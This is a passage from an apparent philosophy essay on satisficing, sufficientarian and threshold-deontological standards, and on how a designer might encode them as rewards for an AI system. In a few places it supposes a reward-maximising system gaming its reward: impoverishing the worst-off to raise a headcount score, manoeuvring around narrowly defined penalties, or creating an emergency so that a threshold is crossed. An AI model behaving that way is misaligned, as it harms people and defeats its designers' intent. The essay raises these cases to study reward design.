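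Two of the other standards avoid this case, because reducing the gift isn't a net improvement on doing nothing and doesn't achieve three quarters of any possible improvement. (A standard that required three quarters of the total good would still let her reduce the outcome to 75.) Both standards still allow an agent to waste good she could have brought about herself, and Tim Mulgan, another critic of Slote, constructed a case in which she does so by killing someone.

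### Killing as a good enough result

In *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, Turri describes a trolley carrying ten people towards a cliff. Mary is on a bridge with two sandbags and a bystander called Bob. She knows the outcome of each of her options, and none would require a sacrifice from her.

| What Mary does | Who dies |
|---|---|
| Throws the heavy sandbag | Nobody |
| Throws the light sandbag | Two passengers |
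| Throws Bob off the bridge | Bob and one passenger |
| Shoots Bob, whose body stops the trolley | Bob |

Mary plainly must throw the heavy sandbag. But saving eight people out of ten seems good enough by a satisficer's standard, so satisficing permits her to throw the light one. It must then also permit her to shoot Bob, because that leads to one death instead of two, and any outcome better than a good enough one is also good enough. All four acts are net improvements, since all ten passengers will die if she does nothing, and each achieves at least three quarters of the possible improvement.

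Maximising consequentialists also face the familiar objection that their view would require a surgeon to kill one healthy person if the organs would save five patients. Slater points out that they can at least reply that the killing has the best results. Satisficers cannot say this about Mary shooting Bob, which they permit even though she has a better option by their own measure.

One response is to count a killing as a bad result in addition to the loss of life. Slater regards this as a large departure from ordinary consequentialism, but a designer could do it easily by subtracting a penalty from the reward. With a big enough penalty, shooting Bob would no longer be good enough. The penalty wouldn't affect the caretaker, because she doesn't kill anyone or do anything else likely to be on a list of forbidden acts.

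### Limits on sacrifice

Turri himself responds by denying that the light sandbag is good enough. He proposes that an outcome is good enough only if it is at least as good as any other the agent could achieve without giving up something that matters appreciably to her. Mary would lose nothing by throwing the heavy sandbag, so the light one is not good enough. By the same condition, the caretaker may not reduce the gift, and the warrior may not make his modest wish, since he would lose nothing by asking for more. Turri thinks it obvious that a person should do better when she would lose nothing by it, so he gives up the claim that Slote used the warrior to defend.

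Turri then revises the case so that Mary has a weak spine and throwing the heavy sandbag would paralyse her. He says, correctly, that his condition doesn't imply that she may throw the light sandbag instead, but the full result is worse than he suggests. The best outcome Mary can now reach without a sacrifice comes from shooting Bob. Under Turri's condition, no worse outcome is good enough, so she may not throw the light sandbag, which leads to two deaths. If she needn't accept paralysis, the only permissible act left is to shoot Bob. Turri admits that his condition is only necessary and that satisficers still need a sufficient one.

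Bradley also considered a version that allows for self-sacrifice. Slater reports that this version does not permit people to prevent good needlessly, but that Bradley rejects it because it permits self-interested acts that are obviously wrong.

### Chappell's limit on willpower

Chappell agrees that a satisficer should permit a worse outcome only when achieving a better one would be too burdensome for the agent, but he measures the burden by willpower, the mental effort of getting oneself to act. Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, observes that philosophers usually understand burdens as losses of welfare but may also include effort or psychological difficulty, and stays neutral between the two views. Chappell argues for effort with two cases. In the first, you could save many lives by donating a certain share of your savings, which you have never considered doing. In the second,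 you set up the same donation while sleepwalking and need only refrain from cancelling it. The donation costs you the same amount in both cases, but he thinks the first demands more of you. He also notes that regular exercise can be very hard for a lazy person even though it does him good.

In symbols, let U be the good an act does and w the willpower it takes, and let X be the most willpower that morality can require of the agent. An act A is permissible if and only if

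U(A) ≥ U(B) for every available act B with w(B) ≤ max(X, w(A)).

The agent must do at least as much good as she could with effort X. If she chooses to try harder, she must do the most good possible with that effort. Chappell sets X at the effort a person would have to be willing to make to show adequate concern for others. A selfish person has to try harder to reach that standard, so X is higher for him and his selfishness doesn't excuse him.

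The caretaker could leave the gift alone with no effort, so reducing it is wrong whatever the value of X. If she is malicious and finds it hard to hold back, Chappell replies that wanting to destroy other people's benefits is incompatible with adequate concern, so X must be high enough to cover the effort of restraint. This gives the right verdict but keeps very little of Slote's view, since Chappell himself says that satisficing only sets the limits within which the agent must maximise. The objection he considers most serious is that his rule seems to forbid personal projects. The effort someone puts into marathon training could nearly always do more good elsewhere, so the training would be wrong. He replies that a lifelong policy of giving up every personal project would take far more willpower than giving up one, though he doesn't regard the reply as decisive.

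### Slater's objections

Slater first objected, in a 2020 paper, that Chappell's rule is too hard on inefficient generosity. Suppose you take your mother to your favourite restaurant instead of hers. Her favourite would have produced slightly more happiness for the same effort, so by Chappell's rule you acted wrongly, even though it would have been permissible to stay at home. Slater grants that a defender could accept this and call it a minor wrong.

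In his 2023 paper, Slater argues that Chappell's rule is also too lenient. He adapts a case from Joe Horton in which two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building, and you can save one or both only by letting your arms be crushed. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so large, but it does not seem permissible to lose your arms and save only one child when you could have saved both. Chappell's rule forbids saving only one as long as both rescues take the same effort. Slater then makes the second rescue very slightly harder, because the other child has a cold that you know you would catch.

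Suppose doing nothing takes no willpower, saving one child takes 50 units and saving both takes 51. Doing nothing is permissible only if X is below 50. But then saving one child is permissible too, because saving both takes more than X. If X is 51 or more, the agent must save both. No value of X permits her to do nothing or save both while forbidding her to save only one. The view can permit murder in the same way, if killing Bob is slightly easier than the better alternative and doing nothing is permissible. Chappell says that doing a little good is never permissible when slightly more effort would do a huge amount, so these results fail his own test.

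Slater considers several repairs. One requires the agent to do the most good possible at *roughly* the level of effort she chooses. Suppose that giving £50 would save a child, that every extra penny would do a tiny bit of good, and that £100 would save two children but feels like a much bigger gift. The repaired rule requires a person thinking of giving £50 to give £99, but lets her stop there. If she must then apply the rule again from £99, she will have to give £100, and the same reasoning may require her to keep giving more until she has very little left.

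Another repair forbids an act only if a similar amount of effort would do *significantly* more good. If "significantly" means by a large fraction of the total, one extra death may not count as significant when a thousand people are on the trolley, in which case the agent is again permitted to kill Bob. If one life is always significant, a donor who could save another life for a few more dollars must keep giving, even though someone who gives the bare minimum has met her obligation.

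Slater finds it more promising to divide the extra good by the extra effort, and to require the better act when the ratio is high enough. In his counterexample, an agent would lose her legs on the way to either the gun or the sandbag, so she may do nothing. Because she hates Bob, she finds it vastly harder to make herself go to the sandbag, which lowers the ratio until she may kill Bob instead. Chappell's earlier reply to malice does not help here. It worked for the caretaker because holding back would have produced a better outcome, but shooting Bob saves ten people and is better than doing nothing. A defender of the theory could measure effort by what a typical person would find hard, but Slater objects that this abandons Chappell's reason for using willpower, that morality shouldn't be too demanding for the actual agent.

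The case of the agent who hates Bob is far-fetched, and a defender of satisficing might accept an odd verdict about her. The case of the child with a cold is harder to dismiss. There, the worst and best outcomes are permissible, but the middle one is forbidden. No minimum level of good can produce this pattern, because any level low enough to permit the worst outcome also permits the middle one.

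Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, doubts that satisficing makes morality less demanding. He compares a moral requirement that people have no real reason to follow with a burdensome law that everyone ignores. Such a law is demanding on paper, but nobody needs to worry about it. Case concludes that a theory is demanding if it implies that people have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things. Chappell accepts that maximising is right about what people have most reason to do, and uses his limit only to decide when they deserve blame. By Case's test, Chappell's theory is as demanding as the maximising theory it modifies. Chappell could reply that being free from blame is a real relief, and many people who worry about doing enough would probably agree.

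### Encoding the standard faithfully

Limits on burden may not excuse a machine from maximising. A delivery robot, for example, doesn't need willpower to take a longer route. If w is zero for every act it can perform, Chappell's condition requires U(A) to be at least as great as U(B) for every available B, which is ordinary maximising. Turri's condition also requires the best outcome from a system that has nothing of personal importance to lose. A designer who accepts either repair can let the robot maximise, and needs the threshold only for the demands its operation places on people.

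If the designer instead wants the reward to match a plain absolute level exactly, she must give the same top reward to every outcome at or above that level. Suppose the shelter needs 18 meals and volunteers are already on their way with 25. The robot earns the same reward whether it turns seven of those meals away or stays out of the way, so only its method of breaking ties determines which it does. The reward still represents the standard correctly, because an absolute level of 18 permits the robot to turn the meals away.

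Rewarding the robot for every meal would remove any incentive to turn meals away, but it would also make 18 meals worse than 25 on nights when the robot has to deliver them all itself. If the designer wants to let it stop at 18 on those nights but still forbid it to turn meals away, she has to change the standard before she changes the reward. She could add a rule against reducing what other people provide, although that rule would depend on what the robot does as well as on how many meals arrive.

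## Thresholds in theories of justice, rights and duty

So far, the threshold has applied to the total good an act does. Eighteen meals can meet that threshold for a shelter and still leave one guest with nothing. Many people who appeal to thresholds, for example in arguments about poverty or torture, care instead about how each person fares or what one person may do to another. To encode such a standard, a designer has to record more than the total good done.

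### Enough for each person

*Sufficientarianism* is the view that justice requires each person to have enough, not equal shares or the largest total. Harry Frankfurt gave its best-known statement in 1987, when he wrote that what matters morally is "not that everyone should have the same but that each should have enough". In one of his arguments against equality, ten people each need five units of a resource to live, but only forty are available. If each got four, all ten would die, but unequal shares could save eight. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, calls Frankfurt's position the "doctrine of sufficiency", on which providing enough is the only distributive goal.

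*Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp, 2003) starts from *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Crisp thinks this view has advantages over equality but lacks a foundation, and he looks for one in compassion. An impartial spectator would feel compassion for people who are badly off, but not for people who are merely worse off than others. Crisp concludes that people should get priority only if they are badly off enough for the spectator to feel compassion for them.

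In Crisp's Beverly Hills case, as he sets it out in a reply to the philosopher Larry Temkin, one wine would raise the welfare of ten rich people from 80 to 82, and another would raise that of 10,000 super-rich people from 90 to 92. He sees no reason to favour the rich just because they are worse off. Most readers will agree, but perhaps only because the super-rich group is so much larger. The super-rich would gain 20,000 units and the rich only 20, so a prioritarian would also choose the super-rich unless she gave each unit for the rich at least a thousand times the weight. If each group had ten people, a slight preference for the rich wouldn't seem absurd.

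Sufficientarians disagree about where to set the threshold. Crisp ties it to compassion, Robert Huseby to contentment and Martha Nussbaum to dignity. Knight distinguishes such a threshold from a level that matters only because of its effects. If people need 100 pills to be free of severe pain and any further pills are merely decorative, a utilitarian will also treat reaching 100 pills as significant. A designer can then reward pain relief without specifying a threshold, since pills beyond the hundredth would add no reward.

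### Counting people or adding up shortfalls

A sufficientarian who can't bring everyone up to the floor needs a way to compare the results. Let xᵢ be the amount person i has, and let t be the level that counts as enough. A *headcount* rule makes the number of people with xᵢ ≥ t as large as possible. A *shortfall* rule makes the total amount by which people fall short as small as possible:

S = Σ max(0, t − xᵢ)

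Anyone at or above t adds nothing to S. The table applies both rules with t = 10. The last column gives the sum of the squared shortfalls.

| Distribution | People with enough | Total shortfall | Total of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 1) | 2 | 9 | 81 |
| (9, 9, 9) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (7, 7, 7) | 0 | 9 | 27 |

The headcount rule ranks (10, 10, 1) above (9, 9, 9), because two people have enough instead of none. The shortfall rule ranks (9, 9, 9) higher, because its total shortfall is 3 rather than 9. Critics of Frankfurt call the headcount result *inverted priority*, because a tiny benefit that lifts someone over the line counts for more than a large benefit to someone who will stay below it. A learner that earned a point for each person with enough would have an incentive to make the worst-off person poorer. Starting from (7, 7, 7), it could raise its reward from 0 to 2 by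 taking six units from one person and giving three to each of the others. The headcount rule makes more sense when falling short by a little is as bad as falling short by a lot, as it is for Frankfurt's ten people.

The shortfall rule gives (10, 10, 1) and (7, 7, 7) the same score. As long as nobody has more than the floor of 10, reducing the total shortfall is the same as increasing the total, so how the total is distributed makes no difference. Squaring the shortfalls corrects this by making one large gap count for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Crisp and Huseby similarly give more weight to people further below the floor.

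Yitzhak Benbaji's *Sufficiency or Priority?* sets out a milder doctrine called weak sufficientarianism. The extra weight for the worse off shrinks continuously to zero as people approach the floor. Above the floor, benefits still count, but a unit counts the same for everyone. One reward with these properties is

R = Σ xᵢ − k Σ max(0, t − xᵢ)²

where k is a positive number that the designer chooses. With t at 10 and k at 1, a very small gain counts 19 times as much for someone who has 1 unit as for someone who has 10.

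### How far the floor comes first

Paula Casal's 2007 article "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" separates two claims that sufficientarians make. According to Farrelly's (2007) summary in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, the positive thesis stresses the importance of people living above a threshold, and the negative thesis denies that certain further distributive requirements matter. A numerical example illustrates Casal's criticism of the negative thesis. If the threshold is 10, the distributions (10, 10, 40) and (20, 20, 20) both have a shortfall of zero, so a sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis can't object to the unequal one, even if it results from racial discrimination. Benbaji's version doesn't distinguish them either, because both add up to 60. Casal concludes that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but can't replace them.

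Knight points out that sufficientarians can drop the negative thesis. They can put providing enough first and consider equality or priority only when two options do equally well at that. This ranking is called *strict* or *lexical* priority, and it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only among words with the same first letter.

Most sufficientarians endorse strict priority, but Knight thinks it excessive. Suppose the floor is 100 units, as he sets it, and a government can either raise one person from 99 to 100 or give 50 units each to a million people who already have 100. Strict priority requires it to help the one person, even if he is at 99 because he gambled away a fortune. In a large population, somebody will nearly always be below the floor, so the other goals would hardly ever count.

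Knight proposes that sufficientarians should treat providing enough as one weighty goal among several. A designer can express this as a single sum only after deciding how much a unit of shortfall counts against the other goals. Knight grants that his proposal requires more decisions of this kind than prioritarianism does.

All these rules score the final distribution, regardless of who brought it about or how. A system that steals three units from a rich person to bring someone up to the floor therefore earns the same reward as one that persuades the rich person to give them.

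### Rights as limits on action

Many people would object to the theft even though it leaves everyone with enough. Gabriel suspects that rights against such treatment may be hard to guarantee in a system guided mainly by optimisation. In 1974, Robert Nozick proposed treating rights as *side-constraints*. On this view, an agent first rules out every act that would violate a right, then pursues her goals with the acts that remain. Nozick contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which treats violations as bad results and aims to minimise them.

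Side-constraints belong to *deontological* ethics, whose best-known versions hold that some acts are wrong however good their results. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), compare the surgeon who could kill one patient to save five with a bystander who could turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one. Each intervention leaves one person dead and five alive, yet nearly everyone condemns the surgeon and most people think the bystander may turn the trolley. A reward that depends only on how many people live and die cannot match both judgements, but a Markov reward can because it may also depend on the action, so a designer could penalise the surgeon's act without penalising the bystander's.

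She would have to define what she was penalising, and deontologists disagree about that. Some object that the surgeon intends a death, others that he causes one, or that he uses the patient's body without consent. These accounts differ on the case of a lifeboat in which everyone will die unless they kill and eat one passenger. The killing may be permissible if the wrong lies in causing death, since it only hastens a death that was coming anyway, but it is forbidden if the wrong lies in using someone.

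Narrow definitions also encourage what Leo Katz calls "avoision", which is legalistic manoeuvring around the terms of a rule. A reward maximiser that had learned exactly which acts reduce its reward would have an incentive to do the same.

### Whose violation, and when

A reason is *agent-neutral* if everyone has it, and *agent-relative* if it belongs to a particular person. Everyone may have some reason to want a child to be safe, but her parents have an obligation to protect her that strangers don't share. Deontological constraints are usually agent-relative too. They forbid each person from committing violations herself, which is different from requiring her to keep the number of violations low.

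Suppose Ana can stop five colleagues from breaking promises to their clients, but only by breaking an equally serious promise of her own. If the aim were to minimise the number of broken promises, she should break hers, but an agent-relative constraint forbids it. Rawling gives a more serious example in *Deontology*, in which a person may not kill an innocent person even if that is the only way to prevent others from killing many more.

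A designer might try to capture this by deducting one point for each promise a system breaks and nothing for promises that others break. In Ana's place, the system would lose 1 by breaking its promise and 0 by keeping it, so it would keep it. But suppose that keeping its promise today will lead the system itself to break five promises next week. A strict constraint still forbids it to break today's promise. Its total return, however, falls by 1 if it breaks today's promise and by 5 if it keeps it, so it will break the promise unless discounting shrinks the later loss to less than 1. To prevent this, the rule has to single out the present act as well as the agent.

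Critics find such constraints paradoxical. If a broken promise is bad, five seem worse than one, so a morality that requires Ana to allow the five broken promises seems to make the world morally worse. A deontologist can reply that wrongs to different people don't add up, because no single person suffers the total. Alexander and Moore answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that harms to different people then wouldn't add up either, and the bystander would have no reason to save the five people.

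They think a deontologist probably needs something like Joseph Raz's idea that a rule can both provide a reason and exclude other reasons. Ana would then have to set aside the good of preventing five broken promises, however large it was. Leaving her colleagues' promises out of a reward would only partly imitate this, because she should still care about those promises when she can protect them without breaking her own.

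### Constraints that give way

An absolutist keeps to a moral constraint whatever the consequences. Kant endorsed the saying that we should do justice even if the world perishes. Many people cannot accept this if torturing one innocent person would save a million others from a hidden nuclear bomb. *Threshold deontology* is the view that a constraint holds until the harm of keeping it passes some level.

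Moore calls himself a threshold deontologist. On his view, as Alexander (2000) explains it in *Deontology at the Threshold*, one may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others from death or torture, but one may, and perhaps must, once enough lives are at stake. Preventing something horrible is also more likely to justify the torture than making people who are already comfortable better off.

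We can write this as a rule. If H is the harm that an act would avert and T is the threshold, an act that violates a constraint is permissible only if

H ≥ T

In the *fixed* version, T is the same for every constraint. In the *sliding-scale* version, T rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Shelly Kagan has discussed further varieties. Moore also applies thresholds to permissions, so a person who is normally free to spend the evening on her own projects may lose that freedom if enough people will die without her help.

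Alexander objects that any value of T is arbitrary, and asks why a thousand lives should justify torture when nine hundred don't. Ellis raised a similar worry in 1992 in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*. Alexander suspects that deontologists add thresholds only to escape counterexamples, and that nothing else in their theory supports having thresholds. He also describes a strange result when the number of people in danger is just below T. If T is 1,000 lives and 999 people are in danger, the agent may not kill an innocent person to save them. But if she drags one more person into danger, she may then kill the innocent person and save all 1,000.

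Moore replies in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) that whether thresholds are ad hoc depends on a more basic question about deontology. On his view, the most stringent obligation prevails, so the threshold is the point at which the duty to prevent a catastrophe becomes more stringent than the duty not to torture. This explains why a deontologist would have thresholds at all, but not why a threshold should be set at 1,000. A related charge is that a theory with thresholds is no longer deontological. Cook, in a thesis defending what it calls moderate deontology, replies that constraints still have primacy in such a theory.

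The choice of number seems the smaller problem. Choosing a speed limit of 30 over 29 is arbitrary, but a town still needs a limit, and sufficientarians face the same question about 99 and 100 units. The case of the extra person is harder because it arises wherever T is placed. A system that received reward for lives saved, and no penalty for killings above the threshold, would have an incentive to create an emergency that crossed the threshold. Moore could say that danger the agent has created doesn't count towards H. That seems right, but the rule would then depend on how the danger arose as well as how large it is.

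A designer must also decide what happens above the threshold. If the agent then simply minimises harm, she may torture a second innocent person to save two more lives. Alexander and Moore note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the sliding-scale version may give exactly the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that puts extra weight on the agent's own wrongs. A deontologist may see this as a threat, but it is encouraging for a designer who hopes to replace the constraint with a finite penalty.

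### Duties to help enough

Duties to help others can also run out. A deontologist who accepts a strong general duty of beneficence can still leave people room for their own projects by putting a cap on what it demands. If hₘ is the help an agent gives in month m, and q is what she owes for the year, she has done her duty if

h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₂ ≥ q

Suppose q is $1,200. She may give $100 a month or the whole sum in December, and she may choose whom to help among the people who need it. If two people need her help and she can aid only one, she may aid either. Philosophers say that such a duty leaves *latitude*. Whether an act is right can also depend on what she did earlier. Giving nothing in December is permissible if she has already given $1,200, but if she has given nothing all year, she must then give the full amount.

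This cap applies to what the agent has given, not to how well off people are. If a famine begins after she has given her $1,200, she owes nothing more under the cap, although a standard requiring everyone to have enough would still not be met. A gift from her neighbour does not reduce what she owes. Someone who shares Moore's view of permissions could add that a severe enough famine suspends the cap.

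The table states these standards as general shapes that a designer could try to encode.

| Shape | Rule | Example | Outcomes only, or who does what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A floor for each person | Bring every xᵢ up to t; if that is impossible, minimise a chosen measure of shortfall | Sufficientarianism | Outcomes only |
| A cap on a duty | Give help worth at least q over the period; nothing more is owed | A yearly duty of aid | Who does what, since only the agent's own help counts |
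| A constraint with a release point | Do not commit the violation unless H ≥ T; an absolute constraint has no release point | Threshold deontology | Both: H measures outcomes, but the constraint applies to the agent's own present act |
| Strict priority | Compare options by the first goal, and use the second only to break ties | Providing enough before reducing inequality | Outcomes only if both goals concern outcomes; who does what if either goal is to respect a constraint |

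## Representing a threshold in a single choice

For a single choice between options with known results, a designer can encode an absolute threshold with a short formula. If x is the good an option does and the threshold is 70, she gives it the value

v(x) = min(x, 70)

which is x or 70, whichever is smaller. The acts worth 40, 70, 85 and 100 then have values of 40, 70, 70 and 70. The three permitted acts tie at the top and the forbidden one falls below them, so the match is exact.

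The formula also works when no option reaches the threshold. An agent who can't reach 70 must do the best she can, and capping values at 70 still ranks an act worth 60 above one worth 40. Simon's simpler scale, which assigns 1 to a satisfactory outcome and 0 to any other, would give both acts 0, so it matches the standard only when at least one option is good enough.

A harsher standard might count every act below 70 as wrong, even when no available act reaches 70. No value function can represent that standard, because some option on any finite list has the highest value, and maximising permits that option.

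### Recasting a theory as a ranking

Philosophers call this kind of translation *consequentialising*. They start with a moral theory that doesn't require maximising anything, and look for a ranking of outcomes on which the theory's permissible acts are exactly those with the highest-ranked outcomes. Dreier described the usual method in 1993, which is to count any feature of an act that is relevant in the theory as part of the outcome. If the theory forbids breaking promises, then a broken promise makes an outcome worse. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this method works for any plausible theory.

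The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* distinguishes three motives for representing a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes. Earnest consequentialisers find it compelling to rank acts by their outcomes, but want to avoid utilitarianism's unwelcome verdicts. Notational consequentialisers think that two theories with the same verdicts differ no more than a temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit. Pragmatic consequentialisers have a use for the ranking. Seth Lazar, for example, wants to apply decision theory to moral rules when the facts are uncertain. A designer who writes a reward for a theory she accepts on other grounds is also a pragmatic consequentialiser. She needs the ranking to give the right verdicts, but she needn't believe that it explains why acts are right.

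In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown argues that some theories can't be recast in this way, even on a generous definition of consequentialism. He requires a single complete ranking of possible worlds such that, for every agent and every finite set of options, the right options are the highest-ranked ones. He proves that a theory has such a ranking if and only if it meets three conditions:

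- *Agent neutrality*: the same options are right whoever is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas*: at least one option is always right.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any choice that includes x.

The harsher standard fails the condition on dilemmas. Martin Peterson has suggested representing a dilemma by a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that each option ranks below another. A reward can't represent this ranking because it gives each option a number, and if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's.

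Rights that work as side-constraints fail agent neutrality, since Ana must keep her own promise and each colleague must keep his. This need not be a problem for the designer of a single system, because she needs a ranking only for that system. She can rank outcomes where the system breaks its own promise below outcomes where other people break any number of theirs.

Brown also presents satisficing as a failure of dominance, and concludes that satisficing theories have no such thing as "the good", meaning the one thing people ought to maximise. That conclusion is too broad, because his example uses a comparative threshold, 80 per cent of the best available result. An absolute threshold, with a duty to do one's best when no option reaches it, passes all three tests, and the thing to maximise is min(x, 70).

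### What the tie leaves out

The capped scale leaves no room for supererogation, because someone who does 100 has done no better than someone who does 70. Any single ranking has this problem, because a maximiser has to take the higher-ranked of two acts, so the better act can't be optional.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the recipe has the same problem. It ranks the outcomes of permissible acts above those of impermissible ones, then ranks morally better acts above the rest. If the act worth 100 ranks above the act worth 70, the act worth 70 is impermissible under the rule that an act is permissible only when nothing outranks it.

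If the designer tries to restore the missing comparison by ranking options by min(x, 70) and breaking ties by x, the four acts are ranked 40, 70, 85, 100, as they were without a cap. Adding a small bonus has the same effect. With values of min(x, 70) + 0.01x, the acts score 40.4, 70.7, 70.85 and 71, and a maximiser has to choose the act with x = 100 however small the bonus is.

If she does not break the tie, something else has to decide between the tied acts. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) describes a satisficing system that compares each proposition about the world with the importance an agent gives to each of its values, and keeps the propositions that reach the required level on every value. The paper leaves the choice between two equally executable actions to future work.

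The tie also conflicts with what most satisficers believe about outcomes. Slote never claimed that a family with 70 is as well off as a family with 100. Brown suggests that consequentialisers can treat "the good" as a technical term for whatever people ought to maximise. A satisficer can then accept that min(x, 70) is the good in this sense while still holding that 100 is better than 70 in the ordinary sense. This is harmless to her view as long as nobody uses the capped scores to measure how well people's lives are going.

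Another objection is that the ranking gets the order of explanation wrong. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that even if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking a promise is wrong. A similar objection could be made against the cap. The designer stops counting at 70 because she has already decided that 70 is enough.

Christopher Howard objects on similar grounds to a ranking that forbids killing one person to stop the mafia killing five. He thinks the killing is wrong because of the victim's value, whereas on the ranking it is wrong because the agent wishes to keep her own hands clean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives earnest consequentialisers a reasonable reply: the victim's value may explain why the agent should prefer not to kill, and that preference may explain why killing is wrong.

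A pragmatic designer can ignore this dispute until circumstances change. Suppose she chose a threshold of 70 because that amount covered a family's food, and prices then rise so that a family needs 80. A person who understood the reason for the threshold would now aim for 80. A system that maximises min(x, 70) still gets no extra reward for exceeding 70, even though the formula ranked the options correctly when she wrote it.

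### Two rankings instead of one

In *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), Portmore proposes a way to restore supererogation. He argues that a person's reason to look after her own interests is not a moral reason but can keep her moral reason to help others from becoming a requirement, and he concludes that a consequentialist needs two rankings.

A simple theory of this kind, called Schefflerian utilitarianism, ranks acts both by the good they do for others and by a total that counts the agent's own good ten times. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. The table applies this test to four acts that leave the agent with different amounts.

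| Good for others | Good for the agent | Adjusted total | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 140 | No |
| 70 | 10 | 170 | Yes |
| 85 | 6 | 145 | Yes |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | Yes |

The act worth 40 to others is wrong because the act worth 70 beats it on both rankings. The other three acts are permissible because no act beats any of them on both. The act worth 100 does the most for others, so the agent goes beyond her duty if she chooses it, but she may choose the act worth 70 instead.

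These verdicts match the threshold only because of the numbers in the agent's column. If the act worth 40 left her with 14, its adjusted total would be 180, so it would be permissible too. If all four acts left her with 10, the act worth 100 would rank first both ways and she would have to do it. The dying warrior, who gives up nothing by asking for more, would therefore have to do so. Portmore's proposal explains why a kidney donor does more than she must, but it doesn't represent the view that 70 is enough.

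A designer also can't combine the two rankings into one number. Brown shows this with a related theory by Theodore Sider, on which an act is right if it is best for everyone in total or best for everyone except the agent. Suppose an agent can give 1 unit each to herself and another person, 1 unit to the other person only, or 1 unit to herself only. With all three options available, she is not permitted to choose the third, because it is best neither in total nor for the other person. If the first option is removed, the remaining two have equal totals, so the third becomes permissible. Brown notes that Schefflerian utilitarianism violates dominance in a similar way.

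### Standards that depend on the best option

A comparative threshold has this feature without appeal to the agent's interests. For example, an act might be permissible if it does at least 80 per cent as much good as the best available act.

| Available acts | 80 per cent of the best | Permitted acts |
|---|---|---|
| 70 and 80 | 64 | 70 and 80 |
| 70, 80 and 100 | 80 | 80 and 100 |

A ranking must treat 70 and 80 as equal to match the verdicts on the pair, but it must place 80 above 70 to match the verdicts on all three acts. No fixed ranking can do both, so no value function that depends only on x can exactly match the verdicts for both sets of options.

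This standard breaks a consistency condition that the economist Amartya Sen named *property beta*. If two options are both acceptable in a small set, then adding further options must leave both acceptable or neither. Here, adding 100 rules out 70 and leaves 80. The standard does satisfy *property alpha*, which requires an acceptable option to stay acceptable when other options disappear. Removing acts never raises the best result, so it never raises the level that the remaining acts have to reach. *Revealed preference and satisficing behavior* (van Rooij 2011) sets out a result by the economist Kenneth Arrow that relies on both conditions. If every finite set contains an acceptable option and the choices satisfy conditions that amount to alpha and beta, then a ranking of the options exists and numbers can represent it.

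Simon's kind of satisficing can break alpha instead. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, models a person who doesn't fully perceive her own preferences. From a long list, she might accept both 80 and 85 because she fails to notice the difference. When those are the only two options, she notices it and accepts only 85. The violation comes from her limited perception, so a designer writing down a moral standard has no reason to copy it.

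She can't dismiss violations of beta so easily. In Slater's case of the collapsing building, if only one child can be saved, saving the child and doing nothing both seem permissible. If the same sacrifice would save two children, doing nothing still seems permissible, but saving only one does not. These verdicts violate beta, and many people find them plausible without believing in any percentage rule.

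One solution is to let an act's value depend on what else is available. The formula min(x, 0.8b), where x is the good done by the act and b is the good done by the best available act, gives 70 and 80 the same value of 64 when they are the only options. When 100 is added, the three acts score 70, 80 and 80. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen proves that for any rule restricting choosers to permissible options, and any set of options, an "as if" preference exists that fits the choice. But the preference may have to change with each set, so the designer's reward needs b as an input.

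Alternatively, she could describe outcomes more fully. In another of Sen's examples, a guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so whether she takes a given slice depends on whether a larger one is on the plate. Her choices become consistent if "taking the largest slice" is part of the outcome. Similarly, "doing 70 when 100 was possible" could rank below "doing 70 when 80 was the maximum". But then no outcome can appear in two different sets of options, so every pattern of permissions satisfies alpha and beta, and we learn nothing about the standard from the fact that a ranking exists.

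She could also keep x as the measure and change how the system chooses. In a model by R. Duncan Luce, which van Rooij describes, a chooser accepts any option that no other option beats by more than a set margin. Luce was thinking of a coffee drinker who can't tell 100 grains of sugar from 101, or 101 from 102, but would probably notice the difference between 100 and 5,000. The 80 per cent rule works the same way, but with a ratio instead of a fixed margin. The designer has to supply the ratio separately from the reward, as with the margin that Abel and colleagues allow around the best policy.

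Someone who knew only which options were permissible would have trouble recovering the scale behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* describes a test for whether two acceptable options are equally good or incomparable. The observer adds a small benefit to one of them. If the chooser now accepts only the improved option, the two were equal, and if she still accepts both, they were incomparable. Suppose the only options are worth 70 and 80. Under the 80 per cent rule, both remain permissible when 70 is raised to 71. The test therefore classifies them as incomparable, although a satisficer would say that 80 is better.

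### Thresholds under risk

A designer rarely knows exactly what an option will produce. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of producing 170 or 40 units of good, for an average of 105. The table compares it with two options with certain results and with a fairly safe option that has a 96 per cent chance of producing 80 units and otherwise produces none.

| Option | Average good | Average capped value | Chance of at least 70 |
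|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for certain | 70 | 70 | 100% |
| 100 for certain | 100 | 70 | 100% |
| 170 or 40 at even odds | 105 | 55 | 50% |
| 80 with a 96% chance, otherwise 0 | 76.8 | 67.2 | 96% |

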